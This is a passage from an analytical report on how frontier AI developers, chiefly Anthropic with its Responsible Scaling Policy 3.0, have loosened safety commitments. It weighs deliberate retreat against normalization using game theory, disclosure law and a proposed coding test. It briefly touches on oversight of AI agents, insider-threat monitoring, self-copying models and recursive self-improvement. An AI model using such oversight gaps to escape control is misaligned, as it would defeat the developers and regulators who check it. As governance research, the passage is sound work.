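Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.

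Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of a forecast, before any rival had forced it to choose. Its explanation included no estimate of how likely the situation was or how much safety research a paused company would lose, so the forecast is hard to check.

In its public post on the new version, Anthropic described three further difficulties. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time they finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build some safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic's example was the highest security level defined by the research organisation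 RAND, which RAND calls "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safety levels, and it said it could have defined them in a way that was easy to meet. It rejected this option because it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have looked much more like normalization, because the old promise would have stayed in place while the standard behind it was quietly lowered.

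### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further in his personal post, writing that unilateral commitments had never been a good idea and that he wished the 2023 policy had not given so strong an impression of being one. He had worked with METR on the original proposal, and he described its aims as pushing companies to build safeguards, trying out practices that regulators could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was not a core aim. METR had suggested an exception if careless rivals rushed ahead, provided a company using it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe.

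People generally took the old policy to mean that models at the highest thresholds would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky's main argument is that he saw no way to build such protection in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either.

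Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted judgement. Gallagher quotes him as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". An employee who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold could have stopped the company's work. Karnofsky does not believe anyone made an unreasonable call under this pressure, though he is not a neutral judge.

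He still thinks some circumstances would justify a unilateral pause. He wrote that he keeps a private document on them, but that he could not turn them into rules in advance because they depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing.

Karnofsky wrote that the revision was first of all about fixing design flaws, whereas the policy's introduction puts competition first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also put competition first. According to Gallagher, he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The two accounts fit together fairly well, since a requirement that takes years to meet is a design flaw mainly because competitors would use those years to get ahead.

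GovAI saw three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept its promise and actually paused, but it believed it would then lose its place in safety research. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. GovAI preferred the third option, though its first reaction to the change had been rather negative. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

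### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects the case against the company. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than silently breaking the commitment later. He also stresses that hardly anyone wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that Anthropic made promises, benefited when people relied on them, and then withdrew them, and he argues that this will make future coordination between companies and governments harder.

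Much of the evidence concerns what Anthropic's employees said about the old policy. When a critic called the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, rebuked him, replying that they were "very clear" and that the policy committed Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum on AI, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that nobody had promised the lines would never move.

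Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its aims, but he wants the company held accountable for having published it. He also doubts that senior employees were deceived, since some of them had helped write the policy.

People outside the company disagreed from the beginning about what responsible scaling policies were. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supported them, arguing that even preliminary ones made a pause more likely if protective measures were not ready in time, though they could not replace regulation. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* criticized them, and proposed renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each with a notice that a company had made it unilaterally in the middle of a race.

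Karnofsky replies that a completely new kind of policy was always going to change a great deal, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. But Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a public commitment in the opening lines and put the exception for careless rivals in a footnote, so it was natural to read the policy as a promise. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule of its own, but it withdrew a commitment that people had reasonably relied on.

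Mowshowitz also points out that the old footnote covered only rivals who went ahead first, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic may be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. The argument that a careful company adds little danger once a careless one has gone ahead does not apply if Anthropic is first, so Anthropic has to rely on its forecast of what rivals would do next.

### What Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024

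In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They thought the enormous cost of training leaves companies little choice but to maximise profit. In their view, investors and suppliers of computing power would not commit billions of dollars to a model that might be withheld for altruistic reasons, and could take their money to a less scrupulous developer. They concluded that policymakers should give such policies much less attention.

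The prediction was right about the pause commitment but is weaker as a general account, because Anthropic kept some inconvenient commitments. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 while still unsure that its models needed them, and Karnofsky describes work across much of the company to make them effective. It seems that Anthropic dropped the commitments that threatened its competitive position and kept those that were demanding but manageable.

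More recent events also count against the strongest version of this case. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, its chief executive announced that it would delay training its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Having new shareholders did not prevent at least a short voluntary slowdown.

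Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit his error if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay is probably too short to count, particularly since smaller experiments continue. But Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

### Time inconsistency

Economists' standard explanation for promises that seem wise to make but foolish to keep is time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. The government may have meant what it said, but everyone could see that it would later have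 a reason to change its mind.

A pause commitment can fail in the same way. In 2023, the promise demanded little of Anthropic because no model was near the dangerous thresholds. It immediately set an example that other developers followed and reassured people who were wary of the company. The promise would be hard to keep later, when a model reached a threshold and its safeguards were not ready. By then the company would already have had most of the benefits and would be better off withdrawing the promise.

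Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to prefer rules that are difficult to change, but Anthropic's policy was fairly easy to change. In version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the executives whom a pause would constrain most can also propose removing it. Breaking a public promise does hurt a company's standing with employees, regulators and customers, and a court might treat the promise as misleading if the company had used it to sell its products. But these consequences were not enough to preserve the commitment.

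Anthropic's staff offer a different explanation. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. A forecasting error like that is an ordinary reason to change a plan. Under time inconsistency, a company withdraws from a commitment without learning anything new, because the temptation to withdraw was foreseeable from the start. Karnofsky's remarks slightly support the economists' explanation, because he wrote that the poor prospects for strong government action were not a recent discovery.

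### The amoral calculator, eroding goals and displacement

Robert Kagan and John Scholz, two scholars of regulation, used the term "amoral calculator" in 1984 for a company that breaks a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan rejected this idea for NASA. Anthropic's managers did weigh costs and benefits, but they changed a rule openly and said that the danger to the public was one of the things they had weighed.

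Kagan and Scholz also described companies as "political citizens", which generally obey rules but resist those they consider unreasonable. Karnofsky's defence is very close to this. A calculating company responds to bigger penalties, while a political citizen may also respond to a better-designed rule. However, a company has a motive to call a rule unreasonable when that rule would have cost it the most.

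In system dynamics, the study of feedback in organisations, Peter Senge described a pattern called eroding goals. When performance falls short of a goal, an organisation can close the gap slowly by improving or immediately by lowering the goal. Suppose a company scores 60 on security against a goal of 100. Each year it closes a quarter of the gap by improving security and another quarter by lowering the goal. After one year it scores 70 against a goal of 90, and after two years 75 against 85. The two figures converge on 80, where the company meets a goal that is a fifth lower than the original.

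Every reduction in this example is deliberate, so people can erode a goal knowingly. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It now sets roadmap goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and it has promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. It also keeps its stricter standards in writing as recommendations to the industry, so that anyone can still see the gap between them and its own plans.

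Political scientists would not call the end of the pause commitment drift. In the classification that James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen published in 2010, drift means that the rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect. The usual example is a minimum wage that legislators never raise as prices go up. Displacement means replacing one rule with another, and version 3.0 is a clear case. Conversion means applying an unchanged rule in a new way, which describes OpenAI's reading of its misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. By this classification, Dekker's maintenance intervals were a series of displacements, although he made them his main example of drift into failure. Both labels can fit the same event because the political scientists classify how a rule changes, whereas Dekker was concerned with the shrinking margin.

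### A game with two developers

An example with two developers, A and B, illustrates the reasoning about rivals. Each must either pause until its safeguards are ready or continue. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company that receives them.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

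If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that A promises to pause whatever happens. If B believes the promise, B still continues, because 4 is better than 3, and A ends up with 0. If A keeps the right to revise its policy, it will withdraw the promise as soon as B continues, and B can predict this. So a unilateral promise does not change B's behaviour in either case.

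A conditional pledge can lead both sides to pause. A promises to pause if it can verify that B has paused, and otherwise to continue. B now has to choose between a joint pause, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 1, so B pauses. But once B has paused, A could get 4 by breaking its word. B therefore also needs a way to verify that A has paused, or a contract or law that holds A to its promise.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that A has a probability p of detecting B if B secretly continues, and a probability q of wrongly accusing B if B has paused. A continues whenever it believes that B is continuing.

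- If B pauses, it gets 3 unless A accuses it wrongly, in which case it gets 0. On average this is 3 − 3q.
- If B secretly continues, it gets 1 when A catches it and 4 when A does not. On average this is 4 − 3p.

B does better by pausing when the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, p − q, is greater than one third. With a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, pausing is worth 2.7 and cheating 2.2, so the pledge holds. If the detection rate falls to 40 per cent, cheating is worth 2.8 and the pledge fails.

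Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains a conditional promise of this kind, for the case where every competitor is demonstrably safe. Anthropic warned there that it would often not know enough to tell whether the case applied, and Karnofsky described these promises as signalling intentions more than solving a coordination problem. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could make detection more likely, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), says that the companies are letting evaluators in but have not yet given them full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

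Karnofsky also doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to catch up. Such a company might also dislike a joint pause, which would leave it stuck in second place. If a joint pause is worth only 0.5 to B, B prefers the race, which is worth 1, and even perfect verification won't help. A conditional pledge therefore works only if every important rival prefers a joint pause to a race. OpenAI's leaders gave some sign of this preference in November 2026, when, UA.News reports, they proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should exceed human abilities.

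A law that fined any company for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as the fine was worth more than 1 unit. Existing penalties are much smaller. Gallagher notes that California's law carries a maximum of $1 million per violation, at a time when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. That maximum is less than half an hour of revenue. Amodei now asks for legislation that would include limits on the pace of development, which is consistent with the company's argument about collective action. In the spring, GovAI had complained that Anthropic was doing less on regulation than its own argument called for.

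### Harm to people outside the game

The table includes only the companies' gains and losses, but the safety frameworks exist because of harm to other people, who make no choices in the game. Suppose the expected harm to the public is 10 units if both developers continue and 6 if only B does. When A pauses alone, it loses 1 unit, B gains 3, and the public is better off by 4, so the total improves by 6 even though A is worse off. With these company payoffs, pausing alone improves the total unless it increases the harm to the public by more than 2 units.

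Anthropic's argument works only if pausing alone would increase the harm. A competitor continuing alone would have to be more dangerous than the two companies racing, because it could no longer learn from the safety research or good example of the company that paused. This is possible. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies become more interested in adopting a responsible practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. But he also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, which makes racing more harmful. Nobody has measured either effect, and the case for the retreat depends on which is larger.

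The game also assumes that each company decides only once whether to stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious, trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resuming, as slowly as possible, only if the talks fail. In terms of the table, the side that pauses first accepts the worst payoff for a limited period in exchange for a chance at the joint pause. Karnofsky, however, thought that in the politics of early 2026 a company pausing alone would look deluded and encourage its competitors, and that a leader in the race can propose a draw more credibly than a company that has dropped out.

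### Deliberate steps that add up

The most important objection to this interpretation is that competition is one of the pressures in Rasmussen's own model. In it, pressure to cut costs moves organisations towards the safety boundary, and the people involved with the Zeebrugge ferry also made conscious business decisions. If deliberate choices ruled out migration, hardly any of his cases would count as migration.

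Defenders of the deliberate reading can answer that the people at Zeebrugge were deciding about berths, timetables and freight, and that none of them decided to accept a greater chance of capsizing. Anthropic was deciding about the safety commitment itself, and it named the danger in the same document. The end of the pause commitment is therefore a poor example of people failing to see what they were doing.

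The answer works for a single step by one company, but less well for the industry. In the two-developer game, both companies understand every payoff and still reach an outcome neither wants. Competitor clauses like OpenAI's could have the same effect. Companies could have a sound reason for every step and together reach a level of safety without anyone choosing it. That would still be migration in Rasmussen's sense, even though every step was deliberate.

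Competition also affects how people judge risk. In the pressure that Karnofsky described, Rasmussen's gradient acted on people's perception of where the boundary lay. By dropping the automatic pause, Anthropic removed a motive to conclude that its models were safe, so a deliberate retreat may have made its assessments more honest. However, GovAI points out that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not provoke the reaction that breaking a pause commitment would have.

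A company that lowered its safeguards only because of its rivals has a reason to restore them once the rivals improve theirs. If it instead finds new reasons to keep the lower standard, it has probably come to regard that standard as normal, which would suggest drift rather than a deliberate retreat.

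## The case that they show the boundary is still visible

To distinguish a deliberate retreat from drift, an observer has to know the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change. Anthropic publishes most of this, and OpenAI published some of it in 2025. On the most favourable view of the revisions, this openness is the opposite of unnoticed drift, because a company that publishes its old limit beside its new one still knows where the old limit was. Critics can then dispute the change, and the company can reverse it.

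### Rasmussen's advice to mark the boundary

Rasmussen's own remedy for migration supports this view. He thought managers should find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people who work near them, and let those people learn to cope there, rather than fight every departure from a planned procedure. He called this the most promising general approach to managing risk, and said that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, which is likely to deteriorate under pressure in unpredictable ways.

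Suppose one plant stays 10 units away from a limit that everyone can see. A second plant is supposed to stay 30 units away from an unmarked limit, but pressure removes a fifth of its remaining margin every year. After five years the second plant has about 9.8 units left (30 × 0.8⁵), slightly less than the first, and its staff may still believe they have 30.

On this argument, Anthropic's old pause commitment was the wide margin. It required more than the company was willing to do, and by Karnofsky's account it pressured staff to conclude that models were below the thresholds. A smaller promise that the company means to keep shows its position more accurately. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its word, approves of another commentator's description of the company as having "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause".

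The current policy also keeps the stricter standard visible. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to the industry and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. NASA's reviewers had no such duty, and they lost sight of the designers' original expectation.

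This protection lasts only as long as the recommendations stay the same. Anthropic expects them to "evolve significantly", and by July it had already reworded two of their thresholds, those for novel weapons and AI research. A future Risk Report could find that the company meets its recommendations because it has rewritten them.

Rasmussen wanted the boundary to be visible to the people whose work could cross it, but a public changelog mainly informs outsiders. Anthropic's staff see much more than the public does, but since version 3.4 the company no longer guarantees the full Risk Report to everyone with regular clearance. The loss may be small, but it goes against Rasmussen's advice.

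### What readers' comments changed

The clearest evidence that visibility works is version 3.1. Anthropic said it wrote this version after readers pointed out two passages it could clarify, one on the AI research threshold and one on its freedom to pause.

Neither edit gave Anthropic a new duty. Version 3.0 had already left the company free to pause. When readers asked for clarity about the threshold, Anthropic chose the stricter reading, which made the rule clearer but also raised the bar. Version 3.4 clarified the threshold and raised it again "in light of further issues that have come up in discussion", without specifying who had raised them.

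Relaxations that a company reversed, narrowed or delayed because of criticism are harder to find. Anthropic's log up to version 3.4 has none. The company has not restored its unconditional pause commitment or its promise to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance. Protection against insiders has partly returned in another form. Anthropic now recommends that developers whose models cross the AI research threshold guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, and it plans to analyse its own development logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It did not present either measure as a response to critics, and neither reverses the exemption it wrote into the ASL-3 standard in 2025.

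OpenAI has not brought back its medium ceiling on release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation, which is close to its old category of persuasion. But the European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, so OpenAI more likely included it for that reason than because of criticism. Google DeepMind and xAI published no changelogs with their 2025 revisions, so a quiet correction there would be as hard to find as a quiet relaxation.

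Criticism may also have stopped some relaxations before companies published a draft. Outsiders could not count those, so the lack of reversals does not prove that public scrutiny is useless. It does weaken the claim that openness lets people correct a bad change, because the corrections on record changed only the wording.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Until 2026, companies could choose whether to explain their revisions, but some now have a legal duty to do so. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow the Californian text closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply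 with the binding AI Act.

| Rule | Change that must be disclosed | Deadline | Is a reason owed? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "material modification" | New text public within 30 days | Yes, a published justification | $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Any update | Full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Yes, a changelog of how and why | For breaches of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
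| New York, RAISE Act | A "material modification" | New text public within 30 days | Yes, a published justification | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under all three, a developer must give a reason, but it doesn't have to be a good one. A company could comply by publishing, on time, a statement that a safeguard had become too expensive. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its own framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That makes it riskier for a company to leave a promise in print after it stops keeping it, which gives the company a legal reason to relax the promise openly.

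The rules also leave different gaps. In California, the developer first decides whether a change is material. When Google DeepMind replaced "will" with "may" in a single passage, that might not have counted as material, even though such edits add up. The EU code covers every update, however small, but the detailed changelog goes to the regulator. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The public could therefore never see the most complete record of a company's relaxations.

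A more basic problem is that the legal duty to justify changes appears to apply to companies' compliance documents, not to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the document journalists and critics follow. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and handles its legal obligations separately. GovAI noted that Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, and OpenAI now has a separate compliance document too. For changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the public relies on Anthropic's own promise to log every one.

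Anthropic's legally protected compliance framework may also be weaker than its voluntary rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that the framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If that is right, Anthropic could weaken its voluntary rules on internal models without changing the text that the law protects.

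Rasmussen had seen a similar choice in the 1990s, when American regulators needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. That was too slow for the technology, so they relied more on general duties and let companies work out the details. In response to worries that this was too loose, governments required companies to document how they carried out the duties and to show the documents to the agency, local officials and the people at risk. The new AI laws follow the same pattern. Rasmussen judged such arrangements by whether the authorities received information about the actual state of the hazard, because "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

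### A visible rule and a hidden hazard

Rasmussen's advice applies to the boundary of safe operation, the point at which people would actually lose control, and not to the redline a company has drawn. He acknowledged that the advice would work only if people could identify that boundary. Engineers could do this for power stations and chemical plants, but he wrote that it was still a research problem for less structured work.

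Working close to the boundary is good advice only once someone has located it, so the first plant in the earlier example loses its advantage when the boundary is uncertain. If the plant's marked limit could be wrong by 15 units in either direction, the plant may stay 10 units away from it and still be past the real limit.

AI developers have not established where the boundary is. Anthropic could not show that its models' biological risk was either low or high, and gave this as one reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Rasmussen also suggested that people practise at the boundary, but this works badly when the danger is a catastrophe, since nobody can learn from one and then step back.

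The AI research threshold is the best available test of whether outsiders can see the hazard as well as the rule, because Anthropic let METR measure progress towards it. The rule is public and fairly exact, and the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the baseline pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders had never had access to. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) lists what METR could see, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

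METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold lies inside both ranges. METR also used a different baseline from the policy, which requires a comparison with progress made without significant help from AI. Even a reader who knows the exact rule and has the best measurement made so far may therefore still be unsure which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

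People with much better access were unsure too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought METR's report and Anthropic's policy showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR itself called this only plausible for the models of mid-July. Its view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its latest assessment.

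The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and which of its findings depended on them. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

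The second reason is a real difficulty for the visible-boundary view, one that Rasmussen's industries hardly faced. Evidence from AI research that shows how close a company is to the boundary may also help others reach it, whereas publishing the pressure at which a boiler bursts doesn't help a rival build a more dangerous boiler. The reason can be valid even though it is convenient for a company with secrets to protect.

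One way around the problem is to show the evidence to people who will not publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would serve Rasmussen's remedy better than any changelog, because they would observe the hazard directly.

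### When judgement replaces thresholds

A public text is most useful for detecting change when its terms are definite. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in TIME in February 2026 that he worried giving up the old policy's binary thresholds could work like boiling a frog slowly, with danger rising and no single moment that sets off an alarm.

A relaxation is easier to notice when a rule sets a number than when it calls for judgment. When Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, anyone could see the change and work out its size. At its highest thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. If reviewers accept a slightly weaker argument each time, the standard loosens even though a redline would show no change. NASA's managers loosened the O-ring launch constraint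 in much the same way.

Anthropic had been moving in this direction since 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic admits that, as a result, developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that when a policy rests on flexibility and strong arguments, and the company can change it at any time, readers mainly have to trust the company.

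Definite thresholds can also hide movement, because a company can keep the number but become more lenient in judging whether its models have reached it. Karnofsky described the pressure to do this. Not every part of Anthropic's policy has become vaguer; for example, the AI research threshold is more precise than it was in February and includes a worked example of what doubling means. Rasmussen did not object to replacing detailed rules with general objectives, provided that someone checked the results.

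To detect movement under the current policy, a reader therefore has to compare Risk Reports published three to six months apart and ask whether an argument that Anthropic accepts in one would have satisfied it in the previous one. Anthropic has promised to report changes in its safeguards and failures to meet its roadmap goals, but not that it has become easier to convince, which its staff might not know.

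Even the precise threshold left room for judgement when Anthropic applied it. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it then announced that it had met the threshold, it relied on expected future models, not its newest one. The duties of external review and delay depend on whether a particular model crosses the threshold, so on the plain wording Anthropic could have met it without having a model that triggers those duties. Readers still cannot tell from Anthropic's public statements which duties now apply.

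### Seeing a change and being able to stop it

Most of the people who can see a change cannot stop it, and the disclosure rules only require notice of decisions already made. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and it published version 3.0 that same day, without giving outsiders a chance to comment on the text first. California allows disclosure up to 30 days after a change, and the EU's deadline of five business days starts once the company has confirmed its update.

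The checks inside Anthropic's policy have limits too. About once a year the company must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures kept people safe. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who can propose changes to the policy, also decides how to interpret it.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model, or have it withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI. But these powers concern the danger from a model, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to rewrite its framework. A published relaxation could at most give the Commission a reason to look more closely.

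Publicity influences other companies and governments, which is why Anthropic wanted a public policy. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and notes that the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But publicity can spread a relaxation too. GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's explanation as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They could not have used that excuse if Anthropic had relaxed its policy without announcing it.

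## Whether revisions follow safety evidence or competitors' moves

Barkett and colleagues suggest that outsiders can partly tell whether a developer is learning or normalizing risk by asking what prompts it to revise its framework. Over many revisions, the changes should track new safety information if the developer is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing risk. They propose coding the direction of each published revision and comparing the results with a timeline of both kinds of event. They have not done this themselves, and nobody else appears to have run the whole test.

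### What each interpretation predicts

| | Learning | Normalization | Deliberate retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Some rules looser, others tighter | Steadily looser | Looser, in large steps with a clear date |
| What comes first | A test result, an incident or a new analysis | Competitive events | Competitive events, or a forecast of them |
| Reason given | New evidence about the danger | The risk is acceptable, or the rule fits badly | Rivals |

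The favourable view of open revision also predicts the learning pattern, because people who can still see the boundary should adjust a rule when they find out more about where it lies.

A developer may relax a rule because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared, as Anthropic said of self-copying models in 2024. If companies wrote their first frameworks cautiously because they knew little, even a company that revised its rules only in response to safety evidence would loosen more of them than it tightened for a while. Until someone examines the reasons for a run of relaxations, it is therefore weak evidence that companies are following competitors.

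Competitive timing has a different weakness. It cannot separate normalization from deliberate retreat, because both views treat competition as the pressure. A coder also has to look at the size of each step and how the company defended it. Many small changes, each justified by the one before, would suggest normalization, while a large change that the company attributes to its rivals would suggest deliberate retreat.

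### Turning the test into a procedure

Anyone running the test would have to answer four questions about each revision:

- **Direction.** Did it loosen commitments, tighten them or do both? The coder needs a rule for a commitment that moves both ways.
- **Stated reason.** Did the company cite evidence about the danger, its rivals, practical problems with the rule, or the law?
- **Preceding event.** What safety news and what competitive news came within a fixed period beforehand? Somebody who has not seen the revision dates should compile the calendar.
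- **Disclosure.** Could a reader learn of the change from the company's own account of it?

The coding rules have to be set before coding starts, because almost every revision comes within months of something that looks like a cause. Two people should then code every case separately and report how far their agreement exceeds chance.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) coded hundreds of changes to safety frameworks and had language models recode the disputed ones without seeing the first answers. The two sets of answers agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a change was material. But nearly all the disputed changes were coded as material, so about 88 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.43.

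### Eight cases

The table applies the four questions to seven revisions and one rewrite that OpenAI has promised. The counts come from Zhu and exclude newly added commitments. No second coder has checked the other entries, and a question mark shows where another reader could reasonably disagree.

| Revision | Direction | Reason the company gave | What came before | Disclosure | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
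| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Looser (47 weaker, 10 stronger) | A year's experience with the old rules | Its own review, which found late and incomplete tests | Changelog, without the wider competitor clause | Learning? |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Looser (30 weaker, 2 stronger) | A sharper focus on the gravest risks | Press reports of shorter safety reviews | Changelog, with gaps | Normalization? |
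| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Looser | Few employees could steal a model | No event named; ASL-3 safeguards were about to start | Changelog and redline | Normalization? |
| xAI, August 2025 | Looser (17 weaker, 10 stronger) | None | Grok 4 scored above the draft's thresholds | None | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Looser (17 weaker, 7 stronger) | "Sharpened" threshold definitions | No clear event | Announcement post | Unclear |
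| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser (56 weaker, 4 stronger) | Rivals, inconclusive tests and slow governments | A forecast about rivals; difficulty ruling out a threshold | Long post, no redline | Deliberate retreat |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Mostly looser | A better definition of the AI research threshold | No event named; the company was close to the threshold | Changelog and redline | Learning or normalization? |
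| OpenAI's planned rewrite, August 2026 | Stricter | More capable models | The Hugging Face attack; Astra near the Critical level | Public post, new text still to come | Learning |

Only two revisions have a fairly clear match, one with safety evidence and the other with a competitor's move. Even these matches are imperfect. Anthropic's competitive reason for version 3.0 was a forecast, so a researcher who matched revisions to rivals' releases could miss the best example of a competitive motive in the record.

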